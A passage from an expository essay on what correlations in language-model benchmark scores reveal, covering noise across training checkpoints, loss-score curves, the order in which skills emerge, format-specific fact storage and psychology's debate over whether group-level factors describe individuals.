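Curves can correlate by chance even if they have no overall trend. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) recounts how the statistician Udny Yule demonstrated this in 1926 with random walks, series that move up or down by chance at each step. A random walk tends to stay above or below its average for long stretches, and two unrelated walks can easily do so at the same time. Yule called the result "nonsense correlation". Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because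 each one is nearly a copy of the one before. Rank correlations have the same problem, which is the subject of *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026).

Correlating the gains avoids the trap but makes noise a problem. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracked a 13-billion-parameter model and found that its scores fluctuated throughout training and its answers to individual questions often switched between right and wrong. Suppose that two skills' true gains between checkpoints are perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A measured gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains two errors, and the measured gains will correlate at only 0.25/(0.25 + 2) = 0.11. If the checkpoints are ten times as far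 apart and the true gains in successive intervals are unrelated, the correlation rises to 2.5/(2.5 + 2) = 0.56.

*OmniVChat* (2026) found the same pattern in a real run, which trained a model to hold spoken conversations about what it sees on video. The researchers tested 51 checkpoints on three sets of questions about the same kinds of skill. Scores on the three sets correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, but changes from one checkpoint to the next correlated at only 0.09 to 0.38. When the researchers averaged the scores over blocks of five checkpoints, changes between blocks correlated at 0.91 to 0.93.

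Noise could produce the low figures even if the sets measure the same skills. The high figures are based on nine changes each, and they could arise without any link between the skills, because if learning is fast at first and slow later, the gains on any two tests will be large early and small late.

A better method is to remove the time trend from both series and repeat the analysis in many runs. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) does this for two other quantities measured during training, and counts each run, not each checkpoint, as one observation. For example, if a correlation is positive in all 90 runs, it is probably positive in at least 96% of such runs.

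### Scores that follow the pretraining loss

Researchers usually track a training run by its pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this loss also predicts test scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. The tasks covered six kinds of skill in both languages, including answering factual questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics.

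Scores rose as the loss fell, with rank correlations from −0.80 on MMLU to nearly −1 on factual questions. These correlations are weak evidence of a link, because a falling curve and a rising one always correlate negatively. It is more informative that the three models' points lay on the same curve. A large model reaches a given loss after training on less text than a small one, yet at equal loss the models had about the same scores on every task. This would be unexpected if loss and scores were unrelated and both simply changed during training. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, gave the same result, although they were too small or too briefly trained to do better than chance on four of the tasks.

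Those four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts. In the larger models, scores on them stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise, while scores on the other eight tasks rose from the start. A shared answer format doesn't explain this grouping. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice questions like MMLU's, but its scores rose early, whereas GSM8K requires a free answer and its scores began to rise at about the same loss as MMLU's. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tasks are harder than the others.

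One could take this result as evidence that the loss is the common cause of all the scores. But the loss is calculated from the model's predictions, so it may only summarise them, like an economic index. Du and colleagues also point out that the probability of a correct answer y to a question x is

p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ(y|x))

where ℓ is the loss on that particular answer, which is not the same as the average loss on all the training text. A model with a loss of 1.8 on mathematics and 2.2 on history has the same average as one with the reverse, if the training text contains equal amounts of each. Such differences may have been small in this study because every model learned from the same mixture.

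If the loss were a cause, models with the same loss should have the same scores however they were trained. Later studies show that this holds only up to a point:

- *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared model sizes and several ways of making a limited supply of text go further, and again found a single curve.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Some models with similar losses then performed differently on other tasks, and some with a lower loss did worse.
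- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a wide network with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 layers on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on the tests.

The loss therefore summarizes progress well among models trained in similar ways, but it doesn't determine their scores. Checkpoints with the same test score can also differ in how much they gain from further training. Mao and colleagues gave two OLMo checkpoints the same further training in arithmetic. Both started at 3.5% accuracy, but the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

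### The order in which skills appear

If all models learned the same things in the same order, a model's loss would show how far along that order it had come, and a single curve for every task would make sense. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found such an order for grammar in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. They tested small models on 67 points of English grammar by checking whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Models with different starting weights, sizes and training text did well or badly on the same points at similar stages. A model's average score predicted fairly well which points it had learned.

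A much simpler kind of model, which predicts each word from the previous four, had different strengths and weaknesses even when its average score was the same, so the regularity did not arise just because some grammar is harder for any system. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similar regularity in word prediction. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints and three types of network, models first relied on how common a word is and later on which words tend to follow longer and longer sequences.

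*What do Language Models Learn and When?* extended the search to a wider range of skills. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them. The researchers wrote or adapted 91 tasks, 53 of them simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital or solving a short logic problem. The other 38 combined simple steps, such as making a noun plural and writing it in capitals.

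They tested about 20 checkpoints from each model, up to the first trillion tokens of training. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. The order in which tasks emerged was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and at least 0.64 for every pair. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained largely on code.

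In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than any of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Those three cases all involved finding a first letter, perhaps because the simple version of that task used whole sentences while the combinations used single words.

If models build combinations out of parts, we would expect them to learn the parts first, but difficulty alone could produce much of this pattern. If a model makes plurals correctly 90% of the time and capitals correctly 90% of the time, and its errors on the two are unrelated, it will do both correctly only 81% of the time. The combination will therefore pass any fixed accuracy threshold last, even if learning the parts did not help the model learn the whole.

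The study also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop without using that task's own scores. For each task, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity when it answered correctly, then based the prediction on tasks with similar activity. The average R² for each model ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. But this R² is the squared correlation between two curves over time, so it can be high simply because both curves rise during training. The prediction errors are a better guide. For the largest model, using only simple tasks as the basis raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86, even though the average error grew from 10 percentage points to 24. With all the other tasks as the basis, average errors ranged from 7 to 20 points across models, which is fairly accurate for most of them. Comparing these predictions with the average curve of the other tasks would show how much of the accuracy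 comes from the internal activity.

### Why the definition of emergence matters

The agreement between models was much weaker when the researchers measured emergence relative to each model's own best score:

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Average correlation between models' orders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of the model's best score on the task | 0.53 |
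| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.50 |

Suppose a weak model never scores above 10% on multi-step arithmetic, while a strong one eventually reaches 90%. If a task counts as having emerged once a model reaches 80% of its own best score, the weak model needs only 8%, which it might reach early through a few lucky answers. The strong model needs 72%, which it reaches late, so arithmetic emerges at different points in the two models. With a fixed threshold of 80%, arithmetic emerges late in the strong model and never in the weak one. The study places tasks that never emerge at the end of the order, so arithmetic then comes late for both models.

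The researchers reasonably prefer fixed thresholds because passing one means the model can do the task, but these thresholds mix when a model learns a task with whether it learns it at all. If two models learned the same 60 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other 30, their orders would still correlate at 0.69. The models did fail to learn some tasks, including many that required reversing a word, so part of the 0.81 correlation comes from the models failing to learn the same tasks. Relative thresholds still give correlations of about 0.5, so the models probably also learn tasks in a somewhat similar order, and noise may have lowered these correlations.

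### Facts learned in one format and not another

Whole tasks may emerge in a regular order even if individual pieces of knowledge do not. Elhelo and colleagues tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, asking about each fact in six formats and with ten wordings. They counted a fact as available in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

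If the model stored each fact once and used it for every format, the fact should become available in a new format as soon as two conditions hold: the model knows the fact in some other format, and it is competent in the new one. In symbols,

E(f,t) ≤ max(E(f,other), E(t))

where E(f,t) is the step at which fact f becomes available in format t, E(f,other) is the step at which it first becomes available in any other format, and E(t) is the step at which the model becomes competent in format t. If the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. The co-emergence rate is the share of facts that meet this deadline. It leaves out facts that became available in the tested format first, because they had no earlier source.

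| Format | Step at which the model became competent | Co-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 | 32% |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72% |
| Choosing the wrong answer | 868,000 | 42% |
| True or false | Last stage of pretraining | 65% |

A missed deadline doesn't show how late the fact was, and some misses follow from the definition of competence. Suppose that when a quarter of the facts become available in a new format, 60% are already available in other formats. At most 25/60, or about 42%, of the facts in that 60% can then meet the deadline, even if the model is learning the format gradually and treats every fact alike.

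A second analysis avoids this problem. Elhelo and colleagues divided the variation in the probability of correct answers into parts due to the fact, the format, and particular combinations of the two. If changing the format affected every fact equally, the combinations would contribute nothing. They contributed 4% early in training and 23% in the finished model, compared with 35% for the facts themselves. Most of the rest came from wording. So a fact that the finished model knows well in one format tends to be easier in others, but there are many exceptions.

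Leaving aside true-or-false questions, when the model could already produce a fact, it could also answer in other formats by the deadline 40 to 90% of the time, compared with 3 to 42% when it could so far only recognise the fact among options. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, which could account for much of this gap.

Such exceptions partly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, as with the medical cases given in two formats, but a shift that affects every question in a format does not. *No Second Run* (2026) tested a model on a coding benchmark with several prompting methods and found that the highest-scoring method changed during pretraining.

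### What the explanations predict for checkpoints

The explanations for correlations between models make different predictions about a single run:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common ability | Unrelated tasks gain at the same moments, beyond their shared trend | Little direct evidence |
| Training compute | Scores depend on progress through training, in a similar way in every run | Holds when data and design are similar |
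| Training for the tests | Scores jump when relevant data enters the mixture | Holds for arithmetic in OLMo-2 |
| Shared subskills | Tasks with a common part improve together, and combinations follow their parts | Mostly holds, though difficulty explains some of it |
| Shared formats | Tests begin to improve when the model learns their format | Mixed |
| Mutual help | A gain in one skill speeds up later gains in others | Not tested by these studies |

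The choice of models to release makes no prediction, because it can't affect the checkpoints of one run.

The evidence that models learn skills in a common order fits the compute explanation best. Models at different points along such an order have correlated scores even if their skills are independent, as in the parity task. A common ability could also produce the order if it grew steadily and each task required a certain amount of it. A burst or setback that affected unrelated tasks at the same time would distinguish this explanation from the compute one.

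Mutual help between skills is harder to detect, because independent skills can also appear in a regular order. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) offers limited evidence on this. It tested how training on one benchmark affects others, starting from an early checkpoint and then from a late one, and found slightly stronger links between benchmarks at the late checkpoint.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

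Repeating a training run with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text, produces models with the same design, data and compute. If runs that are ahead in coding also tend to be ahead in history at the same point in training, neither the general upward trend nor the developer's resources can explain the correlation.

An early result suggests that such correlations may be weak. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and that differed only in their seeds. Their scores varied widely on "stress tests", which add complications such as spelling mistakes, but a model that did well on one stress test was only slightly more likely to do well on another. The correlation was stronger only for some pairs of tests designed to probe the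 same tendency. These models were small by current standards, and the stress tests were variations on one task, so the result may not apply to broad benchmarks.

More recent results differ on how much the seed matters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, a spread no larger than the usual fluctuation between checkpoints. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when only the starting weights varied. If seeds barely change the scores, measurement error will hide any correlation between benchmarks.

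*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of such runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both after sudden spikes in their loss. As with the facts in OLMo-3, total scores were much more regular than individual answers. Models of the same size agreed only moderately on those answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

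Researchers could use the collection to test this directly. At each checkpoint, they would subtract the average score of all runs of the same size from each run's score, which removes the shared trend whatever its shape, and then correlate the remainders between tasks. With ten runs of one size, the correlation would have a margin of error of about ±0.6. Pooling all five sizes would reduce it to about ±0.3, enough to detect a strong common ability if the scores are reliable. The test would have to leave out several of the benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, because models this small do no better than chance on them. It's unclear whether anyone has run this test.

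## Whether correlations between models reveal the structure inside one model

A general factor in the scores of many models does not by itself show that each model contains one general mechanism that handles all the tasks. Psychologists have made the same inference about people. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom et al., 2009) gives the example of Satoshi Kanazawa, who treated evidence for g, the general factor in human test scores, as evidence for a single mental mechanism shaped by evolution.

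We cannot deduce how abilities are connected inside one model from how scores vary across models, or vice versa.

### How the inference fails in both directions

Suppose each model in one group has two separate networks, one for coding questions and one for history questions. Developers with more compute make both networks larger. In a second group, each model sends every question through a single reasoning network. This network is equally good in all the group's models and contributes 60 points on both the coding test and the history test. A model scores another 10 points on a test if its training data covered that subject well.

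| Model | Coding (two networks) | History (two networks) | Coding (one network) | History (one network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

A researcher who inferred the models' inner structure from the correlations between their scores would be wrong about both groups. In the first group, coding and history scores have a correlation of 1, but deleting a model's coding network would leave its history score unchanged. The correlation is 0 in the second group, even though deleting a model's reasoning network would lower both scores by 60 points.

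Even the direction of a relationship can differ between the two levels. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. But if someone has to type faster than usual, they make more mistakes. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use this example to explain why experiments and correlations can show opposite relationships without contradicting each other.

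### Psychology's two disciplines

Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, traced the problem to a split in psychology. Experimental psychologists change people's conditions and compare the results, treating differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists study those existing differences and treat differences in conditions as error.

One of Cronbach's examples is a study in Vienna in which some children watched a film with sound and others read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same in both groups. But scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with learning from the film and 0.30 with learning from the text. An experimenter who compared only the averages would have concluded that the medium made no difference, even though it changed how well the mental test predicted learning.

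Studies of benchmark tables are correlational, while studies that fine-tune a model or disable part of it are experimental. Cronbach hoped that psychologists would unite the two disciplines, but van der Maas and colleagues found in 2017 that the division remained.

Borsboom compares the two disciplines to two teams of aliens studying cars. One team takes a few cars apart and finds systems for storing fuel, burning it and cooling the engine. The other compares thousands of cars from the outside and finds that they differ in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Sporty cars differ mechanically from others, perhaps by having more cylinders, but no single part of a car is its sportiness.

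### When group statistics describe an individual

The psychologist Peter Molenaar worked out when results about a group also hold for its members. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) pictures psychological data as a box whose dimensions are people, variables and occasions. One slice contains many people's scores on one occasion, and its correlations describe how people differ. Another slice contains one person's scores on many occasions, and its correlations describe how that person varies over time.

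A process is ergodic if both slices give the same results. When scores follow a bell curve, this requires two conditions:

- **Stationarity:** a person's average stays constant, without trends or cycles, and the relation between scores on two occasions depends only on the time between them.
- **Homogeneity:** everyone follows the same model, with the same factors, loadings and amounts of error.

These conditions are very strict. If IQ scores were ergodic and 20% of people scored above 115, every individual would score above 115 on 20% of occasions. Borsboom concludes that ergodicity fails wherever people differ in stable ways. Learning and development violate it too, since they change a person's average. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, therefore argue that researchers can rarely apply group analyses to individuals.

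The mathematics explains why. A person's score on a given day is their own average, μ, plus a deviation from it, d. Across people on one day, the covariance of two tests is

Cov(x_1, x_2) = Cov(μ_1, μ_2) + average of Cov(d_1, d_2)

The first term depends on how people's averages differ, and only the second describes what happens within a person. Suppose people's averages have a variance of 90 on each test and correlate at 0.9, so their covariance is 81. Suppose each person's deviations from their averages have a variance of 10 and correlate at −0.8, so their covariance is −8. The tests then correlate at (81 − 8)/100 = 0.73, the same as the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks, even though each person's two scores tend to move in opposite directions.

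In 1997 Molenaar and two colleagues simulated people who each had a different factor structure, with up to four factors, and found that one factor was enough to describe the differences between them. In a later simulation, Molenaar compared people's scores on the population's factors with scores based on their own data over time, and found low correlations, some of them negative. Conversely, even if a single factor explains how each person varies over time, the differences between people can have any structure, because that factor doesn't constrain people's average scores.

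Beauducel and Hilger (2021), in *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals*, prove a more extreme result. Suppose each person's answers all depend on one factor, but the factor is different for every person and the factors are uncorrelated. If every answer has a loading of λ on its factor, any two answers correlate at λ² across people, just as they would if everyone shared one factor. If each answer instead depends on one of q factors chosen at random, the correlation falls to λ²/q. With a loading of 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 in the first case and about 0.41 in the second with two factors.

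One AI model might answer both history and science questions by recalling similar text, while another works out the answers from general principles. If each method works about equally well in both subjects, a factor analyst will find one factor even though the models share no method. Beauducel and Hilger consider it unlikely that every individual has a different factor, but a mixture of a few methods across models is easier to imagine.

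### What a position on the general factor means

A latent variable, such as g, is something psychologists infer from scores and don't observe directly. In 2003 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that differences in a latent variable could cause differences in people's scores even if the variable had no causal role inside any one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least some of its members. If g causes test scores, raising John's g should raise John's scores.

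Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, replies that a person's position on g is only relative to other people. If John scores 1 on a standard scale, 84% of people score lower. His score could fall to 0 because something happened to his brain or because the rest of the population improved, and the two are equivalent in the statistical model. Likewise, Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the 2014 Tour de France if he had ridden more slowly or if a rival had ridden faster.

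If researchers add a hundred stronger AI models to a table and rescale the factor, an old model's score drops even though its weights haven't changed.

Borsboom replies that g could logically cause only differences between people, but he does not find that view plausible or satisfying. It also doesn't support looking for g inside a person. Weinberger's stronger reading makes a claim about individuals, which researchers could test more easily on AI models than on people. They could copy a model, improve the supposed general mechanism in the copy, and see whether all its scores rose in proportion to their loadings.

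Defenders of g have not always been clear about which reading they accept. Jensen wrote that g "could never have been discovered with N = 1", meaning by studying one person. But in interviews he spoke of an individual's g as a cause of their later success at work. Schmank and colleagues say that the theory of general intelligence requires the stronger reading, which they reject in favour of process overlap theory.

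### Checking the conditions for AI models

Borsboom distinguishes three conditions that would allow researchers to carry results from a population over to an individual:

| Condition | What it would mean for AI models | What would carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Local homogeneity | Scores vary together in the same way inside every model | Nothing by itself, but it is a minimum requirement |
| Measurement invariance | Models' average scores differ only because the models differ on the factor | Together with local homogeneity, the number of factors and the loadings |
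| Ergodicity | Every model follows the same stable process | All the results, including averages and variances |

The result for the first two conditions together is partly a conjecture.

It is uncertain whether AI models meet the first condition. Different models learn skills in a similar order, which suggests that they are alike inside. But Fan and colleagues found trade-offs between related benchmarks among small models and not among larger ones, so size may change how abilities are connected. This is weak evidence, because they compared models trained on different data.

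Measurement invariance fails in at least some cases. Two models with the same scientific ability can have different average scores because one is better prepared for the test format, as the newer models' lead in multiple choice showed.

Ergodicity fails both during and after training. During training, scores rise, so the process isn't stationary. After training, each model's weights are fixed, so the differences between models are stable, which ergodicity rules out.

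Even if AI models met all three conditions, correlations between models would show only the pattern of scores within each model, not the mechanism that produces it. One factor might describe how a single model's scores vary, but it could still come from many overlapping processes, as in Thomson's theory.

### What population patterns can suggest about mechanisms

Population data can still be useful evidence about individuals. Much of what researchers know about smoking and cancer comes from comparing smokers with non-smokers. Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that direct statistical inference from populations to individuals, or the reverse, is generally impossible. But they argue that a theory of how individuals work often predicts patterns at both levels, so data from either level can rule it out.

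In the typing example, a theory that included only the trade-off between speed and accuracy would wrongly predict that the fastest typists make the most mistakes. A theory that also included differences in skill would explain both patterns. Borsboom and Haslbeck recommend writing such theories as mathematical models, because intuition is a poor guide to what a theory implies at each level.

Borsboom's 2009 chapter argued, more pessimistically, that almost any theory of individual processes is compatible with any theory of differences between people. Separating a mechanism from the reasons individuals differ in it makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A mechanism alone predicts no correlation, as the models with one and two networks show. It predicts one only when combined with an assumption about how individuals come to differ. Van der Maas and colleagues recommend this combination,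 for example pairing a theory of how people multiply numbers with the assumption that they differ mainly in working memory.

For AI, one such theory could say that coding and history depend on separate mechanisms and that developers' efforts to improve them are unrelated. This theory predicts a correlation near zero, so the positive manifold counts against it. A defender could keep the separate mechanisms but assume, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, that developers who invest more in one subject also invest more in the other. Researchers could check that assumption where developers publish their data and compute.

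This kind of reasoning is in some ways better suited to AI models than to people. Many models share a design, training text or a parent model, so researchers who find a mechanism in one can reasonably expect it in related models. Benchmark correlations can also suggest which mechanisms to look for. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated in Krakauer's data after he removed the first component, so they might depend on a shared mechanism. But they might also correlate because some developers have better data in both subjects, and only an experiment inside a model could distinguish these explanations.

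### What can vary inside one model

A correlation needs something that varies. If a person's ability is constant, as standard factor models assume, repeated testing produces only random error, and that person's scores on different tests won't correlate over time. A finished AI model is an even clearer case, because its weights don't change between tests. Researchers who want a within-model correlation therefore have to decide what to vary, and each choice answers a different question:

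| What varies | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Does the model succeed on the same content in two kinds of test? | The tests need matching content, such as the same facts in two formats |
| Prompts | Do wordings that help on one test also help on another? | The result may reflect only how the model handles instructions |
| Checkpoints | Do two abilities develop together? | Most scores rise during training |
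| Random seeds | Do runs that are better at one task tend to be better at another? | Each run is a different model, so this is a between-model comparison of near twins |
| Damage to components | Do two abilities depend on the same parts? | Some parts are necessary for everything |

Two abilities can be correlated across a model's training checkpoints but not across versions of the model with different parts disabled. If a model had separate networks for coding and history, both scores would rise during training and correlate strongly across checkpoints, but disabling parts of one network would not affect the other ability.

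Damage is the most direct way to find out which parts an ability needs, but it has a trap of its own. In this invented example, researchers disable five components one at a time and record how many points each score falls:

| Disabled component | Fall in mathematics | Fall in history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |

Across the first four components, the falls in performance correlate at 0. Including the fifth raises the correlation to 0.96. That component might perform general reasoning, or it might do something as basic as passing the text on to later parts of the network. Removing a car's battery stops both the engine and the radio, even though driving and playing music are separate abilities. Researchers can partly control for this by checking whether the damaged model still writes fluent text and follows simple instructions.

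### Separate components for the same fact

Elhelo and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on facts. They followed facts through training and also looked for the parts of finished models that each fact depends on. They used four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five kinds of fact, such as a country's official language or the city where a company has its headquarters. The question formats included open-ended, multiple choice, true or false, and two-step reasoning.

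The components were neurons and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For each combination of a fact and a format, an optimisation procedure searched for a small set of components that met three criteria:

- **Necessary:** disabling the set makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- **Sufficient:** when the researchers replace the name in the question with a placeholder, restoring the set's original activity brings the right answer back.
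- **Specific:** disabling the set has little effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format.

The researchers then tested each set on wordings that the search had not used. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, disabling a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. Restoring a set's activity recovered between 69% and roughly all of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The pattern was similar in the largest model, where disabling a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 10 to 93%.

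The procedure barred sets for the same fact from sharing components, which could have created the separation. But when the researchers dropped this rule, the results were similar and the sets still hardly overlapped.

Elhelo and colleagues measured separation with an entanglement score, which is 0 when disabling a set destroys its target and harms nothing else. Separation was more complete in formats where the model has to produce the answer (average score 0.11) than in those where it chooses or judges one (0.21). True-or-false questions had the highest score, at 0.25.

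Within these models, the availability of individual facts depended heavily on question format, yet multiple-choice and open-response scores agreed closely across the models in *OmniVCBench*. Both results can hold because a model could store facts separately for each format, and better models could have more facts available in every format.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a general mechanism, because the search penalised any set of components whose removal harmed performance on other facts or formats. If one component helped the model answer every question, the search would tend to leave it out. The results show that models have some parts specific to a fact and format, but they can't rule out parts that all the questions share. The study also covered only well-known facts, and recalling a capital city may work very differently from solving an equation or repairing a program.

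### How reasoning changes which parts matter

Elhelo and colleagues repeated the test while letting the model reason in writing before it answered. For questions about which country a landmark is in, disabling the set for the tested format reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72% when it answered directly, but by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. They then disabled the set for another format, choosing the one that reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8% when the model answered directly and by 11 to 31% when it reasoned first.

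Written reasoning therefore seems to use parts of the model that otherwise handle other formats. This makes it harder to describe a model as having one fixed inner structure, since two tasks might depend on separate parts when the model answers immediately and on shared parts when it reasons first. Many current benchmarks let models reason at length, so experiments on direct answers may underestimate how much the benchmark tasks rely on the same parts of a model.

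*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* reports overlapping channels for mathematics, science and code, which also suggests partial sharing between these abilities. But a channel can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Disabling the shared channels would test whether the tasks need them.

### Comparing internal overlap with benchmark correlations

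Researchers could test this inference directly by comparing two measurements for each pair of benchmarks: the correlation between their scores across many models, and their overlap inside a single model. To measure overlap, they would disable many of the model's components one at a time and correlate the resulting drops in score on the two benchmarks. Benchmark correlations would be a rough guide to inner structure only if pairs with more overlap also had higher correlations across models.

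The researchers would have to control for difficulty, because almost any damage may lower scores on hard tasks before easy ones. Two hard benchmarks would then appear to depend on the same parts even if they had none in common. Matching benchmarks by the undamaged model's accuracy would reduce this problem. The researchers should also measure overlap in several model families, with and without written reasoning, since two tasks might share parts in one model but not in another.
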